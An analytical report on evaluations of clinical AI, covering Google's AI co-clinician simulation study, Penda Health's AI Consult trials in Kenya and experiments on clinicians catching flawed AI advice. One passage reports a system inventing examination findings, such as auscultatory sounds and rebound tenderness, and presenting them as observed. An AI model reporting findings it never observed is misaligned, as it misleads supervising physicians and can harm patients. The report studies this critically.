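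One scenario involved myasthenia gravis, a disease in which muscles tire abnormally fast. The Talker asked several things at once, and the patient didn't say whether chewing was difficult. The Planner kept that item open until the Talker came back to it. Later the patient held out their arms too briefly to reveal this kind of weakness. The Planner again kept the goal open, the Talker asked the patient to hold the position for 30 seconds, and the arms began to drift.

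Guardrailed AMIE left over a third of its red-flag questions unasked and had no separate agent to look for gaps. The Planner comes closer to doing that job, but it can only pursue questions it has already put on its own list.

### The simulation study

In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 20 outpatient scenarios written by physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess and Stanford. Ten internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, played the patients, and each scored their own consultations right afterwards.

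The residents played every scenario four times: with AI co-clinician, with the same system minus its Planner, with OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime, and with one of three board-certified PCPs. A second resident repeated ten of the scenarios, bringing the total to 30 encounters in each arm and 120 overall. The scripts marked some facts for the patient to reveal only if asked. In a back pain case, for example, the checklist required questions about fever, chills and intravenous drug use.

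Each checklist item earned 0, 1 or 2 points. For red flags, the doctor or AI got 0 for missing them, 1 for asking about some, and 2 for systematically ruling out all the critical ones. The table shows the average share of available points.

| Checklist domain | AI co-clinician | PCPs | GPT-Realtime | AI co-clinician without Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags | 66.7% | 86.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% |
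| Triage | 91.7% | 91.7% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Physical examination | 51.5% | 73.2% | 17.8% | 8.6% |
| Treatment steps | 69.2% | 88.3% | 43.3% | 21.7% |
| History-taking | 80.0% | 93.4% | 48.3% | 36.8% |
| Clinical reasoning | 75.0% | 90.0% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| Whole checklist | 68.8% | 85.3% | 34.8% | 25.2% |

The estimates are rough because there were so few encounters. The 95% confidence intervals for red flags are 51.7% to 80.0% for AI co-clinician, 76.7% to 95.0% for the PCPs and 8.3% to 31.7% for GPT-Realtime. GPT-Realtime was also at a disadvantage because it could not take in continuous video and had to request single frames.

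None of these figures is a sensitivity. An average of 66.7% could mean that the AI got full marks in 20 encounters and none in the other ten, leaving ten patients effectively unscreened. It could also mean that the AI got full marks in ten encounters and half marks in 20, having asked every patient something relevant.

The AI matched the PCPs on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where) even though it missed more red flags, probably in part because some complaints call for a hospital whatever the remaining answers are. In the scenario about unstable angina, a heart condition that can lead to a heart attack, the AI routinely ended the conversation early and insisted that the patient go to the emergency room. This was the right destination, but the AI would not name the tests the patient needed, such as an electrocardiogram. Shah and colleagues found that the AI fell short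 on red flags in the high-acuity scenarios, so in some of these it may have skipped questions whose answers would not have changed where the patient went.

Sending everyone to hospital would not earn good triage marks, though. The version without the Planner left most of the diagnostic work to in-person doctors and scored only 56.7%. Cases are more worrying when the complaint sounds ordinary and the urgency depends on one answer, such as whether a man with back pain has a fever.

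Removing the Planner lowered every score. The AI's red-flag score fell to about the same level as GPT-Realtime's, and its consultations became shorter. A model that can hold a fluent video conversation will not necessarily ask about fever, and most of AI co-clinician's ability to do so seems to come from the Planner, which the patient never hears. The comparison may exaggerate the Planner's contribution if Google built the Talker to rely on it. Karthikesalingam and colleagues describe the Planner as a safeguard that keeps the Talker within safe clinical boundaries, but it only partly prevents omissions, since the complete system still lost a third of the red-flag points.

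### Questions never asked and findings never observed

In the depression scenario, the AI did not screen properly for self-harm. Patients who have thought about suicide may not mention it unless asked. A supervising physician would have a fairly good chance of noticing this gap, because the question is routine for anyone with depression.

The error in the shingles scenario is harder for a reviewer to notice. The AI recognised that the rash followed the area of skin supplied by a single nerve, which is typical of shingles. But it did not ask the questions needed to exclude infectious causes (presumably other infections, since shingles is itself an infection). A reviewer who sees a correct diagnosis with a good reason has little prompt to check whether the AI should have asked more questions first.

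Physical examination was the AI's weakest area. For example, it told the myasthenia patient to "follow my finger", which was impossible because the AI has no finger. But it had some successes. It noticed that a patient with asthma was using an inhaler badly and coached them through the correct technique. It also traced a case of "upper back pain" to a torn shoulder tendon by guiding the patient through an arm test.

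Shah and colleagues also describe a failure they call "contextual completion", in which the AI inferred what an examination would probably show and reported it as a finding. It sometimes reported specific auscultatory findings (what a doctor hears when listening to the body, usually through a stethoscope) when nothing in the consultation could have produced them. In the pancreatitis scenario, the patient pointed to the navel and the AI took this to mean the upper abdomen. Without asking any further questions to check, it also inferred rebound tenderness, which is pain when pressure on the abdomen is released and suggests inflammation inside it.

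An invented finding can be worse for a supervising physician than the blanks in guardrailed AMIE's notes, because it hides the omission and seems to support the AI's diagnosis.

Shah and colleagues recommend that such systems separate what they observed, what the patient reported and what they inferred, and use tags to link each conclusion to the input behind it. A physician could then check a doubtful finding against the recording fairly quickly. Tags would not help with the depression case, because the question was never asked and the recording therefore has no answer to link to.

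### Why general ratings looked better than checklists

After each encounter, the residents filled in the checklist for that scenario and a form called TelePACES. TelePACES has the same questions for every consultation, such as how clearly the doctor explained things, how sensible the list of diagnoses was, and how empathic the doctor seemed. The residents answered most of these on a five-point scale.

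On TelePACES, the AI scored fairly close to the PCPs on the items that seem most central to medical competence. It scored 81.7% for management plans, against 90.0% for the PCPs, and 73.3% for differential diagnoses, against 84.2%. The checklists showed wider gaps of about 19 points for treatment steps and 20 for red flags.

TelePACES has no question about red flags. A resident who noticed that the AI hadn't asked about self-harm would have had to decide which item to mark down, and one who didn't notice would not have lowered any score for it. The checklist, by contrast, includes the self-harm question as an item that must be scored.

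Fluency probably mattered too. The AI remained articulate and professional even when it left out important questions, while the physicians' fluency varied with their confidence about the condition. A doctor's hesitation can alert an observer that something may be wrong. A physician who supervises an AI by listening to it or reading its transcript would not have that clue.

Shah and colleagues cite research on human trainees that gave medical educators reason to trust general ratings, finding them more consistent from case to case than checklists and a better reflection of ability. They doubt that this carries over to AI, and in their own study the checklists were more reproducible. For the ten scenarios played by two residents each, they measured how closely the two rankings of the PCPs, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. Agreement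 was 0.92 for the checklist total and 0.71 for red flags, but 0.14 for clarity of explanation and slightly below zero for addressing the patient's concerns.

The AI still did worse overall on the general form, TelePACES, where the PCPs equalled or beat it on every item. The widest gap on either form was the TelePACES item for taking the patient's past medical history, on which the AI scored 39.2% and the PCPs 92.5%. But TelePACES was poor at showing which omissions could harm a patient.

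Automated reviewers have a similar difficulty with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measured how well an LLM that checks clinical text can tell faulty text from sound text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The LLM scored 0.811 for wrong statements and 0.575 for omissions. Telling it to check for completeness as well as correctness made it flag more texts without making it better at telling faulty from sound. When the researchers tried this on texts with wrong statements but no omissions, the LLM flagged 96.8% of the faulty texts, up from 87.8%, and 72.9% of the sound ones, up from 52.8%. A list of the questions that a given complaint requires would probably help both software and physicians more than a general instruction to be thorough.

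### How 19 wins became "68 of 140"

Karthikesalingam and colleagues wrote that the AI was comparable to or better than PCPs in 68 of 140 areas. The 140 areas are seven checklist domains counted once for each of the 20 scenarios, not 140 separate skills. Shah and colleagues counted 19 comparisons in which the AI did better and 49 in which the two were equal, which add up to the 68. The PCPs did better in the other 72.

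The announcement's arithmetic is correct, but by the same count, PCPs matched or beat the AI in 121 of 140 areas. Excluding ties, PCPs beat the AI in 72 of 91 areas, or 79%.

Ties are easy to get on such a coarse scale. The checklist for the shoulder injury has one item each for red flags and triage, so two consultations that each screened for only some of the red flags would tie. The count also gives every domain the same weight, so explaining how long a shoulder takes to recover counts as much as ruling out a heart attack, which was the red-flag item in that scenario.

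### The test on 98 clinicians' questions

Google also tested AI co-clinician as a tool that answers clinicians' questions by searching the medical evidence, with no patient contact. Physicians prepared 98 realistic primary care queries and specified what would count as an error of commission or omission for each.

They adapted this scoring from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tested 31 LLMs on 100 real cases where a PCP had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors. They would have made up about 64% if the models had chosen actions at random, partly because the cases contain many actions that a doctor must not leave out. The benchmark also shows that doing nothing is an unsafe default, because a program that only ever recommended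 reassurance would have made 29 severely harmful errors.

AI co-clinician answered 97 of the 98 queries without a critical error. One failure in 98 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5.6%. Google did not report whether the failure was an error of omission or commission.

In blind comparisons, physicians also tended to prefer AI co-clinician's answers. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, they chose it over an existing clinical AI tool by 67 to 26 and over GPT-5.4 with web search by 63 to 30, with five neutral ratings each time. On multiple-choice questions about medicines, it scored 73.3%, about the same as GPT-5.4 at 72.7%, while primary care physicians with reference books scored 61.3%.

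These results don't conflict with the poor red-flag score, because the tasks differ in who has to question the patient. A clinician who types in a question has already seen the patient and decided which facts matter. The AI can leave something out of its answer, but it doesn't have to find out that the patient injects drugs, as it would in a video consultation. The 98-query test therefore supports using AI co-clinician as a reference tool, but has little bearing on triadic care, where the AI would deal with patients itself.

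### Would a supervising physician close the gap?

The simulation study gives a good reason not to replace these PCPs with this version of the AI. It provides no evidence that patients would do better with the AI and a physician together, because no encounter had both.

It does allow an estimate of how good the supervisor would have to be. If lost red-flag points stand for missed warning signs, the AI missed 33.3% and the PCPs missed 13.3%. For the AI and a reviewer to do as well as a PCP working alone, the share *c* of the AI's misses that the reviewer catches must satisfy:

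*33.3% × (1 − c) = 13.3%, so c = 0.60*

Nobody has measured *c* for AI co-clinician. A physician who signs off afterwards would probably struggle to catch 60%, since guardrailed AMIE's overseers rarely went back to the patient. A physician who monitored the video live might catch that many, but would save no time.

The pair could also do better than either alone if they tend to miss different things. Wu and colleagues found some support for this when they had a second and third LLM review the first one's advice. Safety improved, and it improved more when the models came from different companies than when the same model checked itself. But all the models worked from a written case, so none had to detect that someone had failed to ask the patient a question. AI co-clinician and the PCPs saw the same 20 scenarios, so Google could at least count how often both lost red-flag points on the same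 one.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) comes closer to measuring the combination. Nine PCPs wrote management plans for a total of 200 scenarios, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their plans. An automated grader, blinded to which version was which, scored both, and the researchers separated useful additions from harmful edits. This design can show what an AI adds to a physician's plan. Testing triadic care would require reversing the roles, with the AI interviewing the patient and the physician deciding what to ask or change.

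The size of the gap is uncertain too. The physician arm consisted of three academic PCPs who knew that researchers were comparing them with AI, and people often perform better when they know someone is watching. The residents could not tell which AI they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a physician. They came from the same two medical centres as the PCPs and may have been generous to senior colleagues. Both problems would make the AI look worse by comparison. A conflict of interest could favour the AI, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and Shah and colleagues declare that they all are or were Alphabet employees. But a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's failures, so the conflict is more of a concern for the favourable results, such as the 98-query test.

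A later Google system outscored physicians overall, reversing the earlier result. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a video version of AMIE with ten PCPs in August, using 100 new scenarios. Professional actors played the patients, and separate physicians graded the consultations. This version keeps the Talker and Planner and adds a third agent that monitors video and audio for clinical signs. It scored 83% on case-specific checklists, against the PCPs' 68%, and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, against their 77%. The two AI systems' scores aren't directly comparable because the scenarios, checklists and physicians differed from those in the earlier study.

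It is less clear whether the newer system has stopped missing red flags. Nagda and colleagues count red-flag questions as part of history-taking, where AMIE scored 86% and the PCPs 78%, and give no separate figure for them. In their published example, which involves a woman with stomach pain, screening for red flags is worth one point out of 20, so an AI could skip it and still score 95%. The graders also noted cases in which AMIE failed to advise the patient about red-flag signs. If researchers report only the total score, readers can therefore miss a dangerous omission with a case-specific checklist, much as they can with a general rating.

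The August result also weakens Google's April argument. If an AI should support physicians because it performs worse than they do, that reason for supervision no longer applies once it performs better. A sounder argument would depend on whether physicians catch enough of the AI's remaining errors to justify the time they spend and the good answers they make worse. Testing this requires measuring the AI with and without a supervising physician, but Nagda and colleagues, like their predecessors, compared an AI alone with physicians alone. Google said in April that it was evaluating AI co-clinician in phases with partners in the US, India, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but that at this stage the collaborations were not intended for diagnosing or treating patients.

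## AI Consult in Kenya: software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI tool called AI Consult to review clinicians' work. The tool checks the patient's record as the clinician types and shows a warning if something looks wrong. Two large studies with real patients have compared Penda clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who didn't.

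The clinicians are clinical officers, who aren't physicians but diagnose, prescribe and refer patients on their own after three years of training and a supervised internship. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one officer says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on. Without the AI, realistically no one would review the officers' decisions for most of these patients.

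### How a warning reaches the officer

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Whenever an officer finishes typing in a field and leaves it, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of each grade of warning. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

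Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark, which requires no action from the officer. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the officer must view and acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whom a clinical officer had diagnosed with tonsillitis. The patient's record already included a blood test showing low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, but nobody had recognised the anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis didn't account for it, and the officer added iron deficiency.

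Penda worked out when to run the check by trial and error. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and felt awkward about taking it back. An earlier version required the officer to press a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits.

Penda also had to decide what should trigger a red alert, because staff who see too many soon start to ignore them. It chose to include missing vital signs. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too. Korom and colleagues say these alerts weren't unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how officers wrote up histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

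### Getting officers to act on red

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers on 30 January 2025. For the other half, it ran the software in "shadow mode", which logged the alerts without showing them to anyone. Penda could compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. If an officer fixes the problem, the software runs again and will probably return yellow or green.

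At first, officers who could see the alerts hardly differed from those who couldn't, with both groups at 35–40% of visits. This was partly because the system had slowed down under load, and some alerts arrived late or not at all. OpenAI also reports that officers often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were.

From March, Penda tried to persuade officers to act on the tool's alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and training sessions used real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Managers told each officer their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers', which surprised many officers. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. Some officers seem to have remained unpersuaded, since the tenth with the highest rates improved less than the rest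 and slipped back towards the end.

The left-in-red rate is an imperfect measure of safety. GPT-4o checks only the record, so an officer can sometimes clear a red alert by writing a fuller note without treating the patient any differently. Ranking officers on the measure gives them a reason to do so. But some evidence suggests that they also learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45–50% in the other group.

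### The 2025 quality study

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. (The group sizes in their paper add up to only 39,579. The AI group had 20,589 visits according to the paper and 20,859 according to OpenAI, so the total of 39,849 was probably calculated from a group size with two digits swapped.) To look for errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had used AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as a clinically meaningful error.

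The table covers the main period, after the coaching began. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the study's reported number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

All four reductions were statistically significant. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which was not statistically significant. The 13% reduction therefore seems to reflect both the software and a determined management campaign. Visits were also longer in the AI group, with a median of about 16 minutes compared with 13 in the other group.

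The physicians who rated the visits found a treatment error in about half of those where clinicians had AI Consult. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions in errors. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement beyond chance about what counted as an error was low, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one.

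A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. An officer who had always asked about vomiting but never wrote it down would appear to take better histories once the software flagged the omission. This may be why history errors fell the most. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

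The colours corresponded to the physicians' judgements, except on tests. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final check on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. The green checkmark is therefore weak reassurance. Penda added it so that officers would stop waiting for a possible alert. This makes sense for speed, but it could encourage officers to treat the checkmark as an all-clear.

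### The randomised trial

The quality study found no significant difference in how patients felt. A separate trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, focused mainly on patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

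The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis, delayed referral or wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which reported events counted as treatment failure.

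Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, so the best estimate is a 23% cut in the odds of failure, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% cut to an 8% increase.

It looks contradictory that the AI group had slightly more failures and yet an odds ratio below 1. The likely reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. The trial randomised officers, who differ in where they work and how many patients they see. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, whatever the officers do, the AI group's total will look worse. An invented example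 with two clinics shows how this works:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients went to the clinic with more failures. The trial's main analysis allowed for differences between clinics and between officers, so it mostly compared like with like. That is the right approach, but the apparent benefit therefore depends on a statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

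Accounts of the trial can give different impressions depending on which figure they use. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, while University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Both are correct, but the trial did not establish a benefit.

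### Better notes, and perhaps better decisions

The family physicians also graded the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 68% for the completeness of the note and 71% for the treatment plan. These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the physicians were again grading what officers wrote, and officers in this trial could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be GPT-4o's wording. When Agweyu and colleagues counted specific decisions instead, they found little change. Among patients with a fever, officers used antibiotics correctly for 42% with AI Consult and 46% without. New diagnoses of high blood pressure, treatment for it, malaria prescriptions and referrals for malnourished children didn't differ significantly either. Some of these groups were small, so the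 trial could have missed a modest improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two Nigerian clinics, can distinguish better care from better notes. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Clinic physicians then examined the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check.

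The Kenyan panel also reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases.

Ignored alerts can't account for most of the 716 unjustified responses. Even if every officer who followed the advice fully or ignored it completely was wrong, at least 289 of the responses must have come from officers who followed it in part. An officer might order the test the alert recommended but still prescribe an antibiotic the patient didn't need. Counting how many alerts staff respond to would miss such errors. The review covered only alerts that appeared, so it can't show how many serious errors AI Consult failed to flag.

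Officers also have to recognise bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 uses of the earlier, button-operated version. Potentially harmful advice appeared in 115 (7.8%), and officers adopted it at least partly in 67 of those (58%). They acted on helpful advice only 22% of the time.

The officers' tendency to leave their notes unchanged could explain much of this apparent preference for bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly endorsed a mistake already in the officer's note, or failed to object to it. An officer who then changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice, whereas doing the same after good advice would count as ignoring it. Officers left the record unchanged in 62% of all cases, so both percentages may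 partly measure how rarely they revised anything.

### The infant with a raised heart rate

Michigan Public reported the best-known case. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The software showed a yellow prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a heart murmur through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect and started the boy on medication, and he may need surgery. Njeri says that without the prompt, she would have sent him home.

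The case shows that a checker can lead a clinician to a sign that isn't in the record. Nobody had written down a murmur, but the recorded heart rate was enough to prompt the examination. Much still depended on Njeri, because officers are free to ignore a yellow alert.

One case can't show how often this happens. Fever alone raises the heart rate, so the same prompt would presumably appear for many infants whose hearts are normal. Listening to a chest is quick and harmless, so the extra checks may be worthwhile, but judging that would require knowing how many such prompts officers receive and how many defects they still miss. Njeri says about half the recommendations are helpful and the rest are seldom wrong.

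The boy's visit came after the trial ended. If he had been in the trial and Njeri had missed the murmur, he might well have counted as a success. His cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and unless the defect caused trouble in that time, his parents would have had nothing to report by phone.

### Why patients did not measurably benefit

The short follow-up is one reason better decisions might not appear in the results. Untreated anaemia or high blood pressure is unlikely to cause a crisis within two weeks. Many patients in primary care also have illnesses that go away whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore produce only small changes in outcomes.

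The quality study's figures suggest that any reduction in treatment failures would be small. Treatment errors fell by 13%. If every treatment failure resulted from such an error, and all errors were equally dangerous, failures would also fall by 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17, or roughly 12 fewer failures in an AI group the size of the trial's. The reduction would be smaller if many failures have other causes, or larger if red alerts tend to catch the most dangerous errors.

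The trial had little chance of detecting a difference of 12. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If AI Consult prevents a quarter of failures, which is close to the trial's estimate, two groups of this size would have about 94 and 71 failures, a difference of 23. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 13 in either direction (the square root of their sum), or about 16 after adjusting for the tendency of patients of the same officer to have similar results. A difference has to be about twice that size to be statistically significant, so the trial would miss a benefit this large about two times in three. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

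The trial may also have tested a weaker version of the programme, because it added no incentives for officers to heed the alerts, and the quality study had found much smaller effects without active coaching. The trial began in the same clinics four days after that study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent eleven weeks using AI Consult and may have kept the habits they learned. Either problem would reduce the measured difference between the two groups.

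Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may decide that the visit failed. If AI Consult leads officers to prescribe fewer unnecessary drugs, it could therefore score worse on any outcome that relies on patients' reports.

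This explains why a useful tool could have produced these results, but it isn't evidence that AI Consult helps patients, because a tool that mainly improved the paperwork could have produced them too. The trial makes a large benefit over 14 days unlikely, but it is less informative about rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to the AI. However, only 31 patients in the whole trial died or went to hospital, which is too few to rule out a small increase.

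### Signs that nobody recorded

During the quality study, Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports, which give some idea of where a checker fails. In three reports from the AI group, the software raised an alert that the officer either didn't see or didn't act on. One concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. In three reports from the comparison group, the software logged red alerts in shadow mode that might have prevented the error if anyone had seen them. One of those patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. In three more cases, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which an officer prescribed an unsafe drug in early pregnancy.

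In the last three reports, the history or record was limited because either nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete. AI Consult could not have changed the outcome.

A man with back pain and a spinal infection could fall into any of these groups. If the officer records a temperature of 38.5°C and diagnoses a muscle strain, the software has a good chance of flagging the mismatch. If the officer records no temperature, the missing vital sign should trigger a red alert. But if the officer never asks whether the man injects drugs, the note may look complete. GPT-4o could still suggest the question, but Penda relaxed its threshold for this kind of gap, so the suggestion is less likely to be a red alert, which the officer has to read.

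The physicians who rated the notes had the same blind spot, so the study's error rates don't reveal how many dangerous signs went unrecorded.

A checker has an advantage over a physician who signs off an AI's interview afterwards, because the patient is usually still in the room and the officer can ask the missing question at once. That works only if the officer types during the visit. Some Penda officers used to write their notes later, when the patient might already have collected the medicines, and Penda had to coach them to stop. OpenAI suggests that a future version could work by voice, to reduce the typing. If it listened to the whole consultation, it could also pick up answers that the officer heard but didn't write down, though it would still have to identify the questions nobody had asked.

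## Experiments with wrong AI advice: how often clinicians catch the error

Researchers can most easily measure how many AI errors clinicians catch when they know where the errors are, either because they planted them or because experts marked the ones the AI made on its own. In recent studies of both kinds, the share clinicians caught ranged from about 16% to 82%. This share seems to depend largely on what a reviewer has to know to recognize an error.

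### Trained physicians and wrong recommendations

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared as a preprint that year and in NEJM AI in 2026. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For each case, they could consult ordinary reference material and a recommendation from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

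Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They graded the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was wider for the first-choice diagnosis, which was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

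These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on its three sound cases, it got the first diagnosis right in only about 62% of the altered ones (about 54% using the adjusted difference). This estimate is the closest the trial comes to a catch rate, because the researchers graded final answers and did not ask anyone to point out errors. It also does not measure whether clinicians notice questions that nobody asked, because a written case supplies the facts.

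Physicians chose whether to look at ChatGPT's advice, which makes the result more relevant to practice, because an experiment that shows everyone the advice may partly measure obedience to the experimenter. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The others presumably didn't see the planted errors, so the drop among those who looked was probably larger than the averages suggest. Since the rates were similar, there is also no sign that bad advice in half the cases discouraged physicians from consulting ChatGPT, though their use of it could have changed between the first case and the last.

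The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference was harm from the errors. The comparison group had correct advice from ChatGPT, which may have raised its score. If the physicians given flawed advice would have diagnosed 62% of the altered cases correctly on their own, the errors did not lower their accuracy.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses when an AI assistant's suggestions were visible and when they were hidden. In this simulation in Spain, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while the assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. Its suggestions were hidden from the doctor in 120 of the consultations. The researchers did not plant any errors. When the assistant's leading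 suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden.

So doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. They made it 17 percentage points more often when they could see the suggestion, which may reflect automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant seemed to help. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in about 75% of consultations with it and 62% without. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

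The Pakistani trial also can't show what the AI course achieved, because both groups took it. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, writes that AI training made no difference to automation bias, but testing that would require a group of untrained physicians, who might have done even worse. The trial does show that after 20 hours of training, including practice in criticising AI output, physicians given flawed advice still performed much worse than those given sound advice.

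### A traffic light from three other models

Members of the same team then tested a warning shown next to the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians, all with some training in AI (at least 10 hours, according to the trial's entry on DecenTrialz). Each physician had six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time three of the six recommendations contained planted errors for every physician.

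Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who also saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

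If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. That would be a useful improvement from something a hospital could add cheaply, although the interval also includes a very small improvement. The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both.

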